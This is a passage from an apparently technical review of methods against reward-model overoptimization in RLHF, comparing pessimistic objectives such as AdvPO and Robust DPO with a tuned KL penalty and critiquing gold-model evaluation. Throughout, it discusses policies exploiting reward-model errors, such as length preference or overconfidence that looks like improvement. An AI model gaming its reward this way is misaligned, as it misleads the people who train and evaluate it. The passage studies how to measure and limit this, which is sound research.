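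For language models, Yan and colleagues report better results than standard RLHF on most benchmarks they tried, and greater stability in long training runs. Benchmark scores test overoptimization only indirectly. A policy can become worse at answering ordinary users while its multiple-choice score stays the same. It can also improve on a benchmark for reasons unrelated to the reward model's errors.

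In the 2026 language-model test of Robust DPO, Ahmed and colleagues used an ambiguity score in place of their theoretical radius. Any improvement in that test therefore supports the score as a practical rule, but is little evidence that the theoretical set contains the true reward.

### Does worst-case training beat a well-tuned KL penalty?

None of these results settles this question, because the comparisons either omit the KL penalty or don't show that it was well tuned.

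Wang and colleagues set the KL coefficient to zero for every method. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty worked like early stopping. If it does here too, a tuned penalty would bring PPO to roughly its peak gold reward of 1.20, which assumes perfect early stopping. That is below the best regret method and well above worst-case value. Only a run with the penalty could confirm this.

In the AdvPO experiment with human preferences, both PPO and AdvPO used a KL coefficient of 0.05. The comparison shows that AdvPO can outperform PPO at that coefficient, but PPO might have done better with a different one.

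The summarization test by Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), reported earlier, compares the alternatives most directly. In that test, the pessimistic reward was an almost exact substitute for the KL penalty but did not clearly improve results. Similarly, χPO clearly outperformed DPO only when the KL coefficient was too small or training lasted too long.

The experiments agree more consistently that a pessimistic objective can make a policy less sensitive to weak regularization or long training. They conflict on whether it raises the best achievable performance. AdvPO beat PPO, but optimizing worst-case value did much worse than PPO in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. Both methods have a max-min form, but AdvPO builds its uncertainty set from the preference data and measures improvement over good responses. The other method uses an $L_1$ ball that doesn't depend on which responses were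 compared, and it doesn't measure reward relative to a baseline. These differences could explain the conflict, although the experiments also differ in model size, data and judge.

A relatively small experiment could give a clearer answer. Researchers could train policies with every combination of five KL coefficients and five radii, including zero for each, and repeat each combination with five seeds, for a total of 125 runs. The best run with a zero radius would represent ordinary RLHF with a tuned penalty, and the best run with a zero KL coefficient would represent pure worst-case training. Comparing these with the remaining runs would show whether combining the two methods helps. Wang and colleagues used two GPUs per run for their half-billion-parameter policy, so an academic group could run an experiment of this size.

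Some recent training runs use no KL penalty. Wang and colleagues cite two examples from 2025. Hu and others trained models to reason using PPO with rule-based rewards, and Yu and others removed the penalty when training on long chains of reasoning. A rule can check whether a mathematical answer is correct, so there is no learned reward model to exploit in the usual way. These results don't show that it is safe to remove the penalty when the reward comes from a model of human preferences.

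### Small models, related judges and the stopping problem

The experiments with AdvPO, RPO and the method of Yan and colleagues used policies of about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues used a policy of half a billion. A larger policy may be better at finding errors in a reward model, but a larger reward model may have fewer of them, so it is hard to predict how the benefit of robustness changes with scale. The AdvPO paper describes tests at around 70 billion parameters as a useful next step outside its scope.

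Short responses can also hide failures. Wang and colleagues limited responses to 128 tokens in their experiment, which leaves a policy little room to exploit a preference for length, one of the most common reward model errors. AdvPO's gold-model experiment allowed up to 512 new tokens.

Gold models let researchers measure rewards thousands of times, but these models can share errors with the proxy. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the proxy and the gold model both belong to the DeBERTa-v3 family, and the proxy was trained on the gold model's labels. The proxy may therefore share any bias that the gold model picked up from its own labellers, such as a preference for confident answers, in which case a policy that became overconfident would appear to improve. The gold reward measures how well a method protects against the difference between the two models, which may be smaller than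 the difference between the proxy and what people want. Having people compare a sample of the final responses would help reveal these shared errors.

The peak gold reward also tends to be too high because it is the maximum of many noisy measurements. Taking the maximum favors measurements with positive errors, just as optimizing a learned reward favors outputs whose reward is overestimated. Suppose the true gold reward stays constant over ten checkpoints and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest measurement will exceed the true value by about 0.08 on average. This bias favors methods with a long, flat peak over methods with a sharp one, because more of their checkpoints are close enough to the true maximum for a positive error to produce the highest measurement. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and measuring its reward on another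 removes this advantage.

Second, an engineer usually has no gold reward to show when to stop training, and the proxy reward keeps rising after the gold reward peaks. One option, used with AdvPO, is to monitor the estimated uncertainty, but this helps only if the uncertainty set covers the errors that the policy is starting to exploit. Another is to have people compare each new checkpoint with an earlier one, but detecting a small decline takes hundreds of comparisons. A method with a slightly lower peak may therefore be the better choice if its gold reward stays near that peak for longer. Researchers should report the gold reward at the end of training and at fixed KL distances, as well as its peak, so that readers can see this difference.

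There is even less evidence about deployment. Researchers at ByteDance wrote the AdvPO paper and contributed to RPO, and researchers at the AI company Baichuan contributed to the work of Yan and colleagues. This shows that industrial laboratories have studied these methods, but not that either company uses them in its products. The experiments described here also provide no evidence that a frontier developer trains its models against a reward uncertainty set, or that doing so would improve a frontier-scale model.
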